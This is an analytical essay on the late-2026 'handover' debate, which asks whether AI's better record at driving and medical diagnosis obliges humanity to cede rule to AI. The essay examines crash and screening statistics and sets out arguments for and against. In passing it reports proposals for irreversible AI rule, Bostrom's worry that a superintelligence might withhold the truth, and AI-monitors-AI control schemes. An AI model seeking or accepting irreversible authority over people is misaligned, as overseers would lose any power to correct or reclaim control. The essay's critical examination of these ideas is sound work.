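# Whether AI's superiority at driving and diagnosis supports a duty to let it govern

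## The argument that better performance obliges us to let AI govern

Computer systems now drive taxis and read medical scans, and in some of that work they make fewer mistakes than people do. If a machine drives more safely than a person, it's natural to conclude that we ought to let it drive. A more ambitious argument applies the same reasoning to government. People often govern badly, and AI may come to do it better, so perhaps we ought to let AI govern too. Since the autumn of 2026, people in and around the companies that build AI have been arguing over "handover", the proposal that humanity should entrust its direction to AI.

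Political philosophers already had terms for two related ideas. Epistocracy is rule by those most likely to decide correctly. Algocracy is rule by algorithms or, more loosely, public decision-making that depends on them. A benefits office that uses software to rank claims is algocratic only in the loose sense, because the software doesn't govern. Handover would be algocracy in the strict sense, defended on epistocratic grounds.

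Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI does better than people at some tasks, such as driving.
2. Where AI does better at a task, people ought to use it or follow its judgment.
3. Governing is a task of the same kind, with higher stakes.
4. AI governs better than people do, or will.
5. So humanity ought to cede rule to AI.

Premise 1 has decent support in some areas. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Premise 2 is easier to attack, because someone might hold that people have a right to drive themselves, or that a patient may turn down the better diagnostician for no reason. Even if we set those objections aside and grant the duty in full for driving and medicine, we still have to ask whether it extends to government.

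That depends mostly on premise 3. Driving is a bounded task, meaning one with an agreed goal, observable outcomes, and many similar cases to compare. Everyone in the car wants to arrive without hitting anybody, crashes are easy to detect, and a fleet makes millions of similar trips, so researchers can count the crashes. Diagnosis is bounded too, though less neatly, because a biopsy can often show whether the tumour was there. Such a result is ground truth, meaning an outcome or verified fact against which one can score a judgment. When ground truth comes late, researchers use a proxy measure, which is something they can measure now in place of the outcome that matters, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer survival.

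Governing appears to differ from driving and diagnosis in at least four ways. First, its values are contested, since people disagree about what a government is for much more than about what a taxi is for. Second, its feedback is slow. A bad lane change shows within seconds, but the damage from a bad pension law may take thirty years to show, and by then a dozen other things could explain it. Third, much of governing has no ground truth. No test can settle whether a country should have gone to war in the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, and philosophers dispute whether such questions even have a procedure-independent standard, one that makes a decision right or wrong whatever procedure produced it. Fourth, citizens have influenceable preferences, meaning that the decision-maker's own choices can change them. A government that runs the schools and writes the laws can alter the wants by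 which people later judge it.

AI might still govern well in spite of all four, but a good driving record is poor evidence that it would. Adding "with higher stakes" doesn't fix this. If we ought to pick the better driver when one life depends on the choice, we may have even more reason to pick the better legislator when millions do, but higher stakes also make it worse to be wrong about premise 4. A taxi firm can try its software in one city and withdraw it if it fails, whereas humanity has only one future to entrust to anyone.

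### Advice, delegation and rule

Even if the first four premises are all true, it isn't obvious what follows, because "letting AI govern" covers very different arrangements. People could consult AI for advice, as when a finance minister reads its forecast and then decides. They could delegate particular decisions, such as the timing of traffic lights or the first ruling on a tax appeal, and keep the power to review the results and end the arrangement. Or they could cede rule, which means giving up final authority over collective decisions, including the power to reclaim that authority.

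A passenger in a driverless taxi delegates one trip. She picks the destination, can end the ride early and can take the bus tomorrow, and a regulator can order the whole fleet off the road. A patient with an AI diagnosis is in much the same position. The diagnosis may draw on far more knowledge than she has, but she still decides whether to consent to treatment. The cases that make premise 2 attractive therefore involve advice and delegation, and even a perfect analogy between driving and governing would only support more of both. To support ceding rule to AI, the argument also needs the premise that people would do worse by keeping the power to take decisions back than by giving it up.

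This extra premise has some plausibility. If AI judges better than people about nearly everything, it presumably also judges better when someone should overrule an AI, so a human veto would mostly block good decisions. Similarly, a passenger who can grab the wheel whenever she feels nervous may cause more crashes than she prevents. But the veto also applies when people are mistaken about the AI, and then it may be their only protection. The veto's value depends on how sure anyone can be that premise 4 is true before ceding rule, since doing so removes the chance to find out and change course.

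Performance, however good, also doesn't obviously give AI political authority or legitimacy. Political authority is a right to make decisions that others are obliged to obey. Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of making and enforcing political decisions. Someone can be excellent at a job and have neither. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference from knowing better to being in charge.

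### The pilot, the doctor and the pastry-cook

Nothing in the argument requires a computer. Plato made it in the fourth century BC, with human experts in the machine's place.

In the *Republic* (488–489) Socrates compares a democracy to a ship. The owner, who represents the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is rather deaf and short-sighted and knows little about seamanship. The sailors, who represent the politicians, fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. They insist that navigation can't be taught and are ready to kill anyone who disagrees. They drug the owner, raid the stores, and praise as a true seaman whoever is cleverest at helping them get control. The philosopher, who ought to be steering, is represented by the one man aboard who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds, and the sailors consider him a useless stargazer.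 Socrates adds that people who need ruling should go to the person who can rule, just as sick people, rich or poor, go to a doctor.

In the *Gorgias*, Plato offers a reason why they don't. He imagines a doctor and a pastry-cook competing before an audience of children over which of them understands good and bad food. The doctor would starve, because the cook aims at pleasure and the doctor at health, and the children can't tell the difference.

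Replacing Plato's stargazer with an AI nearly completes the modern argument. Steering is a skill, and those who have it should steer. Ruling a city is also a skill, and somebody has it or could acquire it. Plato also offers an explanation of why most people would refuse to be ruled this way. His explanation is convenient for the argument and a little suspicious, because it treats every objection from the ruled as another sign of their ignorance.

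The best-known modern reply is Renford Bambrough's, in *Plato's Political Analogies* (1956). A pilot knows from the stars how to reach Egypt, but the owner or the passengers decide whether to go there. Plato presents the quarrel on deck as one among ignorant men about how to steer. Much political quarrelling is about where to go, and the stargazer has no special standing on that question. The same objection applies to medicine. Doctors don't normally ask patients whether they want to be healthy, but only because almost everyone does. When a patient would rather have eight good months than fourteen bad ones, the doctor can use medical expertise to describe the choice, but not to make it.

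Plato partly recognized that being skilled at a task doesn't mean knowing whether it is worth doing. In the *Gorgias* (511–512), Socrates remarks on how modest ships' pilots are. A pilot brings a man, his family and his goods safely home from Egypt, charges two drachmas at most, and walks quietly along the shore beside his ship. He is modest because he can't tell which of his passengers he has benefited by not letting them drown.

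A Platonist can answer that the philosopher-ruler knows the good, and so knows where to sail as well as how. But the comparison with a pilot then no longer supports the argument, because no pilot has knowledge of the right destination. The Platonist would have to show separately that such knowledge exists and that this particular ruler has it. Defenders of AI rule have the same burden, since a perfect driving record is evidence that an AI can steer, not that it knows where to go.

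Aristotle came at the matter from the passengers' side. In *Politics* III.11 he takes up the objection that only a doctor can judge whether a doctor has treated someone well, which would seem to mean that only experts should choose officials or call them to account. He replies partly that many people together may judge better than a few good ones, as a dinner to which many contribute can beat one that a single host provides. His other reply is that in some crafts the maker isn't the best judge of the work. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the guest judges the dinner better than the cook, and the pilot judges the rudder better than the carpenter who made it. (So the pilot turns up again, this time as a customer.)

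In the same chapter, Aristotle doubts that ordinary citizens are fit for the highest offices. He wants them to elect the officials and review their conduct. Citizens would delegate the work but keep the final say, and a skilled AI official could fit into that arrangement fairly easily. The house example also has a weakness, because it relies on a fault, such as a leaking roof, that the resident soon notices. Plato's children eat the pastry themselves and still judge it wrongly, because the pleasure comes now and the harm comes later. Whether citizens are more like the householder or the children depends on how soon and how plainly bad government hurts them.

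### From superior knowledge to "God"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed the best human minds in practically every field. Such a machine's beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true on most topics. Bostrom infers that we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible, acting on its judgment in place of our own. He calls this the principle of epistemic deference.

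Bostrom applied the principle to the question of what goals to give a superintelligence, which is narrower than a theory of government. Nobody can confidently write down the correct values, and a civilisation that had fixed its best moral opinions in place a few centuries ago would have fixed its errors too. He therefore suggests describing the right values indirectly and letting the machine work out what they are. One candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The machine would do the reasoning, but it would still be reasoning about human will, in an idealised form.

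The condition "whenever feasible" is hard to meet. To defer sensibly to an oracle, people need to know that it reports what it believes, and a machine that knows the truth might have reasons to withhold it. Bostrom spends much of the book on that danger. A second difficulty is closer to Bambrough's. People who defer to a machine about whether a vaccine works still decide whether to vaccinate. More accurate factual beliefs don't justify deferring to the machine on every question about what to do, which would come close to letting it govern.

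One way to close the gap is to claim that AI would have superior moral knowledge too. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes handing control to "philosophically reflective" AIs. It argues that they are likelier than the default course of events to reach, or get close to, the right answers to important moral questions, and less likely than humans or unreflective AIs to commit some horrendous moral error. Like Plato's argument for a ruler who knows the destination, this assumes that moral questions have right answers and that reflection brings a mind nearer to them.

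The essay responds to the worry that a handoff would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the default path disenfranchises many more beings, and more seriously, because it may leave huge numbers of digital minds without rights. It suggests that one promising way to hand off is simply to give AIs basic political rights. Whether this is a mild step depends on how many AIs there are, since AIs with votes would at first share rule with people and could later outvote them on everything, without anyone having decided to cede rule.

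Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a more everyday case in *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. He treats the state as a service provider and moves from robot refuse collectors to robot legislators. The argument is appealing because most of what citizens get from the state is a service, and a single vote among millions gives nobody much control over the state. Citizens might therefore seem to lose nothing if a new provider does the job better.

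I think most critics would answer that whoever oversees a provider remains in charge. A council that uses robots to collect refuse still decides how often they collect it, who pays, and what to do when they fail to turn up, and it can replace them if they perform badly. The legislature has the final say on decisions of this kind, so if an AI took its place, nobody could remove the AI unless people had kept some power for themselves.

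Alexander offers five versions of handover, which differ a good deal on this point. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first part of a newsletter series on the subject, arranges what are evidently the same five along a slider that starts with human control today and moves through Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and several times removed elected governments, later returning power to civilians, so a Kemalist AI would presumably leave ordinary politics to people and step in only when the constitution was in danger. President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI model, suggests an AI in an existing office, and Parliament of Angels suggests a body of many AIs rather than one. "Night-watchman state" is an old term for a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and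 does little else. Night Watchman may sit so far along the slider, despite doing so little, because nobody could dismiss a watchman strong enough to stop everyone else from using force.

According to Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, Alexander seems to favour the "God" version. If people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, meaning that it has the goals they want it to have, Alexander would prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could ever determine that it was fully aligned. The proposal's appeal depends mostly on that condition, since ceding rule to an AI that is all-knowing and wholly on humanity's side looks safe almost by definition. It is still an open question whether people could ever know that they had such an AI, and whether "humanity's side" is a single side.

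Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that better performance obliges us to let AI govern. Zhou thinks every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills, so nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition for a machine to serve. A permanent settlement would then leave permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. If Zhou is right, more intelligence wouldn't help, because there is no such volition for Bostrom's machine to find. That is a strong claim, but Zhou needs it only for the most ambitious versions of handover. A Kemalist AI would only have to detect when someone was overthrowing the constitution, which doesn't require working out what humanity wants.

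### The quarrel of late 2026

Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks when the essay appeared, reports that many people there see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that it was better than everybody dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with higher support inside the companies, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. The figure is very uncertain because it is one newcomer's estimate rather than a poll result.

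The employee's reasoning is more informative than the number. He thought AI government was coming anyway and that the alternative was worse. He didn't make the argument from performance, which is that AI would govern better and people therefore ought to let it. People in this debate shift between all three claims.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, calls the belief that AI will sideline humans anyway the "silent consensus". He attacked it in a lecture at Harvard in October, and then in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website that he presents as his own view and not necessarily the company's. He told the Harvard audience that people in the industry share the belief because they find the outcome inevitable, not because they think it good, and that he "despises" the consensus. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball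 Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also reports his argument that someone who held this view five or ten years ago, and heard a description of today's AI, would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. That is a fair point about the speed of displacement, but it doesn't show that displacement won't come. Ball concedes as much, saying that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

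*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post on how AI might come to govern, by an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". He wrote that handoff is easy to oppose in principle, but that for decades the entities that bet on the machines have been the ones that succeeded, and that organisations give over more and more of themselves whatever they set out to do. People would then cede rule through accumulated delegation, without anyone ever choosing it. This may be the most realistic route. But a prediction that people will be pushed into something gives them no duty to do it, and if competition is doing the pushing, the winners will be the best competitors, who needn't be the best governors.

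OpenAI's leaders publicly oppose handover. Sam Altman had already said on a podcast that people should "deeply control the future". Observers took the remark as aimed at Dario Amodei, the head of rival Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, with the company as co-author, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but also to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is an unusual reply to the numbered argument, because they try to keep premise 4 from coming true, at least by a wide margin, rather than dispute the inference.

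Amodei's own position is harder to pin down, partly because the accusation against him was vague. On 25 November Axios reported that executives at rival companies were objecting to an idea widely held at Anthropic, that people should give up "some decision-making power" to a superintelligence. Critics told Axios that this led towards forfeiting free will. Amodei answered that he did not believe in surrendering human free will to AI, that it was absurd to suggest he did, and that a constant theme of his essays was that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. The charge and the denial concern somewhat different things. Surrendering "some decision-making power" is delegation, which nearly everyone accepts, and as Mowshowitz points out, anyone who sets an AI to write software has already done it. The dispute is about letting AI rule, which goes further than delegation but not as far as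 surrendering free will. Amodei's commitment to democratic government of AI does seem to exclude that.

Mowshowitz believes Amodei's denial, at least as far as the public record goes. The closest thing he found to a contrary statement was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which he doubts the company had fully approved. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, gives the slide's wording, "utopia ruled by god in a box", which came out in litigation. The slide is several years old, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei now intends. Williams is unconvinced by the denial and thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely's main doubt doesn't depend on the slide. Amodei says democratic oversight will take years, yet he expects enormously powerful AI as soon as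 next year, and no public ever voted on whether to build it. On that view, people could lose final authority even if no one in charge favoured handover, because the AI would arrive before the institutions needed to oversee it.

The most awkward criticism for opponents of handover comes from Mowshowitz, who opposes it too. In *AI #197* (2026) he welcomes the number of people who now say they are against it. But "Handover is not the plan", he writes, "is not a plan". Once a superintelligence exists, there will be strong pressure to let it run things, and he thinks every known alternative is either worse or too unstable to last. He cites the computer scientist Boaz Barak as an example. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, with the aligned systems always kept ahead of the misaligned ones. But Barak himself says the current path doesn't lead there. Getting there would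 require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Suppose Mowshowitz is right about all this. Handover would then be the least bad choice for people who had already built a superintelligence, and that might be true even if it governed no better than a decent parliament. Any duty to hand over power would come from the lack of better options. People could still avoid incurring that duty by not building a superintelligence, which Mowshowitz himself concludes is the only alternative to handover he knows of that isn't at least as doomed.

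## Check how the superiority was measured

People on both sides of the debate over letting AI govern mostly accept that AI already beats humans at some tasks. They argue much less about how researchers established this. But how far AI's record in driving and medicine can support a forecast about government depends on how researchers compiled that record.

### Counting crashes

To show that a machine drives more safely than people, researchers have to count its miles, decide what counts as a crash, find comparable human driving, and work out how much of the difference could be luck.

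Waymo has the largest record and analyzed it itself. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

A crash rate depends on which crashes are counted. Until June 2025 American regulators made driverless-car companies report any physical contact. Human drivers report far less. By the federal estimate that Waymo uses, police never hear about 60 per cent of the crashes that only damage property, or about 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are. Waymo focuses on crashes that injured anyone, inside its car or outside, whoever was at fault. Its cars had 0.67 of these per million miles.

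Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It raises the injury count to allow for unreported crashes, then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. This gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the distance Waymo's taxis drove. The taxis had about 180, which is 82 per cent fewer. They also had 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

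The adjustments affect the size of the reduction but don't reverse it. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. Using the wrong unit could distort the comparison more. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and American drivers have about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. If it were compared with the crash rate instead, a fleet as safe as the average driver would look over 70 per cent worse.

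The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved highly automated cars from several companies. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They thought 159 crashes might have met that test, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver. On that count, Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68 per cent lower than that of people driving in the same areas. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

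Sixty-four is a small number, so luck could have affected it. If rare events happen independently, their count typically varies by about its square root, which here is 8. The usual margin for 95 per cent confidence is twice that, or 16, which is a quarter of the count. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, so the true ratio is plausibly within about a quarter of that figure. Teoh and colleagues give a range of 0.25 to 0.40, which is far below 1, so luck is a poor explanation for Waymo's lower rate. In Austin Waymo did 3 per cent worse than people, but it had only two crashes there, which is too few to show much.

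Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, because no federal rule makes companies report them. They also had to choose their own human benchmark. For San Francisco, they put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo puts it at 6.71. This fivefold gap arises at least partly because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts. Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than both benchmarks, by 90 per cent in its own analysis and by about 76 per cent in the other. If the true advantage had been 20 per cent, the choice of benchmark could have determined whether Waymo's cars appeared safer than human drivers.

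Both analyses compare Waymo with the way people actually drive, so the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That's the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but less so for a sober and careful driver wondering whether she ought to stop driving. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with attentive, unimpaired drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition. Empty taxis also make Waymo's injury record look slightly better, because nearly half of the 64 Waymos had no one inside to injure, though that can't explain why they crashed less.

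### How many miles without a death

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, because even 271 million miles of driving is too little for one to mean much. Kalra and Paddock explained why with a short calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND.

Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in any given mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the car is no deadlier than human drivers, we need a deathless run so long that a car with the human death rate would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

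(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p (the rule of three). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just showing that it is low enough, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

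Waymo's total is just short of 275 million miles, but reaching that number wouldn't settle how its fatality risk compares with that of human drivers. The calculation assumes that nobody dies. It also uses a death rate for all American roads and vehicles, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets. On the streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as the human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none either.

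The calculation has two other weaknesses, one that overstates the evidence for the car's safety and one that understates it. First, it treats all the miles as driven by one unchanging car, although Waymo pools results from successive versions of its software and hardware, and an early version's good record is weaker evidence about a later one. Second, it ignores everything engineers know about the car apart from its mileage. A safety researcher makes this complaint in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a specialist mailing list, arguing that nobody would build such a car without plenty of precautions, so good miles add to confidence people already had. That seems right to me as a description of how engineers work. Defenders of AI rule could make a similar argument, but they would then have to produce the evidence for their earlier confidence.

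The rule of three applies to any rare failure. To be 95 per cent confident that a kind of government causes a national catastrophe less than once a century, we would need about 300 country-years without one. A hundred countries could provide that evidence in three years, but only if their failures were independent. If they all ran on the same AI, one flaw could cause a catastrophe in all of them at once, and their record would be closer to three years of evidence about a single government.

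Crash rates also miss bad driving that happens to hurt nobody. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

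None of this would have changed the 82 per cent figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes with injuries. California evidently wants more from a driver than a low injury rate, including obedience to the police. People only partly agree on the goal of driving. They agree most about avoiding crashes, which is partly why researchers count them.

### Scoring a diagnosis

Missed tumours are harder to notice than collisions because they can stay hidden for years. Medical researchers therefore begin by choosing a reference standard, the test or follow-up they accept as ground truth. In breast screening, this is usually a biopsy for women with a suspicious scan and follow-up for the others to see whether cancer appears later. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Researchers need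 both numbers because a machine that flagged everybody would be useless despite its perfect sensitivity.

Even good scores don't show that using the machine helps. For that, researchers run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the new method, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, assigned 105,934 women in this way. In one group two radiologists read each scan, which is the standard practice. In the other, software sorted the scans into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists to spot cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the final results:

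| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent range of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would count as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, and they narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer cancers between screening rounds, which is true of the count, but the range leaves room for a small increase. The clearest gain was in labour. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites earlier results from the trial that include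 a 44 per cent fall in the work of reading scans.

The same review reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The trial's sensitivity is the number of cancers found by screening divided by the total of screened and interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5 per cent. If all of the extra 1.4 cancers were overdiagnosed, meaning that they were real tumours that would never have troubled the woman, AI would have prevented no interval cancers, and their rate would have stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Measured sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 out of 8.16, or 78 per cent, so most of the apparent improvement would remain even if the extra detection had helped no one.

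That supposition is probably much too pessimistic. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. But that is an inference about what the tumours would have done if left untreated, and treatment normally prevents anyone from finding out. As Sánchez notes, the trial's researchers didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

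The reference standard is also open to dispute. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 of the women. The original readers made 119 mistakes if the standard is whether the woman turned out to have cancer, but 37 if it is what a trained person could have seen.

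Measured accuracy also depends on the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a study of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The first human reader caught 44 per cent of the cancers and the AI caught 54 per cent, both far below the Swedish figures. Longer follow-up gives more cancers time to appear and be counted as misses, and a single reader is also likely to catch fewer cancers than two readers would. These disputes are narrow compared with political ones, because everyone involved agrees that the tumours existed and that dying of cancer is bad.

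Mammography software does only one job, so a language model that helps with whatever is wrong with the next patient is a closer comparison to an AI ruler, but the evidence for it is weaker. The strongest recent trial is probably *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. It ran in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. The researchers randomly chose which officers got a language model's advice inside their record system. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had learned something from the model would still know it at the next consultation.

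Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial was therefore compatible with a useful benefit or with none. Yet when experts reviewed 2,000 of the records, the odds that the written diagnosis was appropriate were 74 per cent higher with AI. Judged by its records alone, the system would have looked like a success, even though the trial didn't show a clear improvement in patients' health.

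A supporter of deference might blame the humans and argue that if doctors mostly waste good advice, perhaps they should stop overruling it. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 per cent of them. The officers followed it fully in about a fifth. In an older trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. R&D World reports that on real emergency cases from a Boston hospital, OpenAI's o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a close one 67 per cent of the time at check-in, ahead of two physicians who had the same information.

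Maybe they should, but these solo scores come from cases that people had already written up, and the researchers didn't measure whether patients recovered. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* describes similar results from text-only simulated patients. Randomised trials have had less favourable results. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports one in which a model with European certification saved time on each case without making diagnoses more accurate. This evidence also ages quickly. GPT-4, o1 and whatever the Kenyan clinics used in mid-2025 are well behind the models of December 2026, so a disappointing trial is weak evidence of what the newest models could do. It does show that careful measurement takes a long time, even when the outcome appears within two weeks.

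### Trust in stages

Regulators can't always wait for a full trial. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the decisions for the next 400 patients afterwards, then check a weekly sample.

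The rule of three shows roughly what each stage could establish. If physicians notice the errors that occur, 100 prescriptions without a serious one would support 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 3 per cent, and 500 would support the same confidence that it is below 0.6 per cent. To show with that confidence that a harm affects fewer than one patient in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 cases without it. Stages of 100 and 500 make much more sense for acne creams than for chemotherapy, because most mistakes with the creams are mild and a patient can stop using them.

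Utah also keeps the power to end the pilot at every stage. A government could adopt AI the same way, first asking it for advice and then delegating small decisions to it as its record grew. Ceding rule couldn't be a later stage in that process, because nobody could reverse it.

### A checklist for other tasks

Besides the three marks of a bounded task, the evidence from roads and clinics suggests looking for prompt feedback and an independent judge. That makes five things to check before treating an AI's record at some task as a reason to hand the task over:

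1. People agree on the goal. Otherwise a high score may only mean that the AI is good at something many of them don't want.
2. Someone can observe the outcome. Injuries qualify, and overdiagnosis mostly doesn't, because nobody sees what an untreated tumour would have done.
3. Feedback comes promptly, while the system that made the decision is still in use and people can still correct it.
4. There are many comparable cases. Without them, nobody can build a fair human benchmark or tell a low rate of disaster from a lucky run.
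5. The performer can't influence the judge. Waymo supplies its own mileage, but it can't persuade someone with a broken leg that the leg is fine.

Prompt feedback and plenty of similar cases are also close to what psychologists look for before they trust a human expert's intuition, so the list doesn't hold machines to a special standard. Tasks meet its conditions to different degrees. A central bank's task of meeting an inflation target fits them better than a parliament's decision whether to go to war. An AI might still be good at a task that meets none of the conditions, but its record couldn't show that, and people who gave it the task would be relying on something other than the kind of evidence that made driverless taxis persuasive.

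## Ask whether the decision has a correct answer

Radiologists can misread a scan because whether a tumour is there doesn't depend on what they conclude. The claim that AI would govern better than people similarly assumes that some political decisions are right and others wrong, whatever people decide. If so, an AI might find the right ones more often than a parliament does, but if there are no right decisions, it can't be better at finding them.

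A jury's verdict can be judged by a procedure-independent standard, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't. A jury that follows every rule can still convict the wrong person. A raffle, by contrast, has no rightful winner until someone draws a ticket, so a fair draw can't pick the wrong one. Many philosophers think political decisions are more like verdicts. On the usual account, which Fabienne Peter describes in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, a correct decision exists independently of how people decide, and democracy's legitimacy depends at least partly on finding it.

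### The parts of a pension decision

Suppose a country pays pensions from the age of 66 and its parliament is considering raising the age to 68. Part of the question is factual, such as how long today's fifty-year-olds will live and how many bricklayers can still lay bricks at 67. Another part is about how to achieve an aim. If the aim is to stop the pension fund running out of money, parliament needs to know how much a higher age would save once some of the people affected have claimed disability benefit instead, and whether higher contributions would achieve the same aim with less hardship. These questions have answers that don't depend on what parliament decides.

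The rest is about values. A woman who dies at 90 would draw her pension for 22 years instead of 24 and lose about 8 per cent of it. A man who dies at 76 would draw his for eight years instead of ten and lose 20 per cent. An AI could estimate these losses for every occupation, perhaps better than the finance ministry. But even correct estimates wouldn't show whether it is fair to take a larger share from people who die younger, or how much that matters compared with higher taxes on young parents.

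People may also disagree about which question they are answering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of a presidential election, which might be about who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Likewise, "Should we raise the pension age?" might mean "Would it be fair?", "Would it balance the fund?" or "Do voters want it?" Raising the age could be fair and balance the fund even though voters don't want it. An AI could balance the fund perfectly without settling the question citizens were arguing about.

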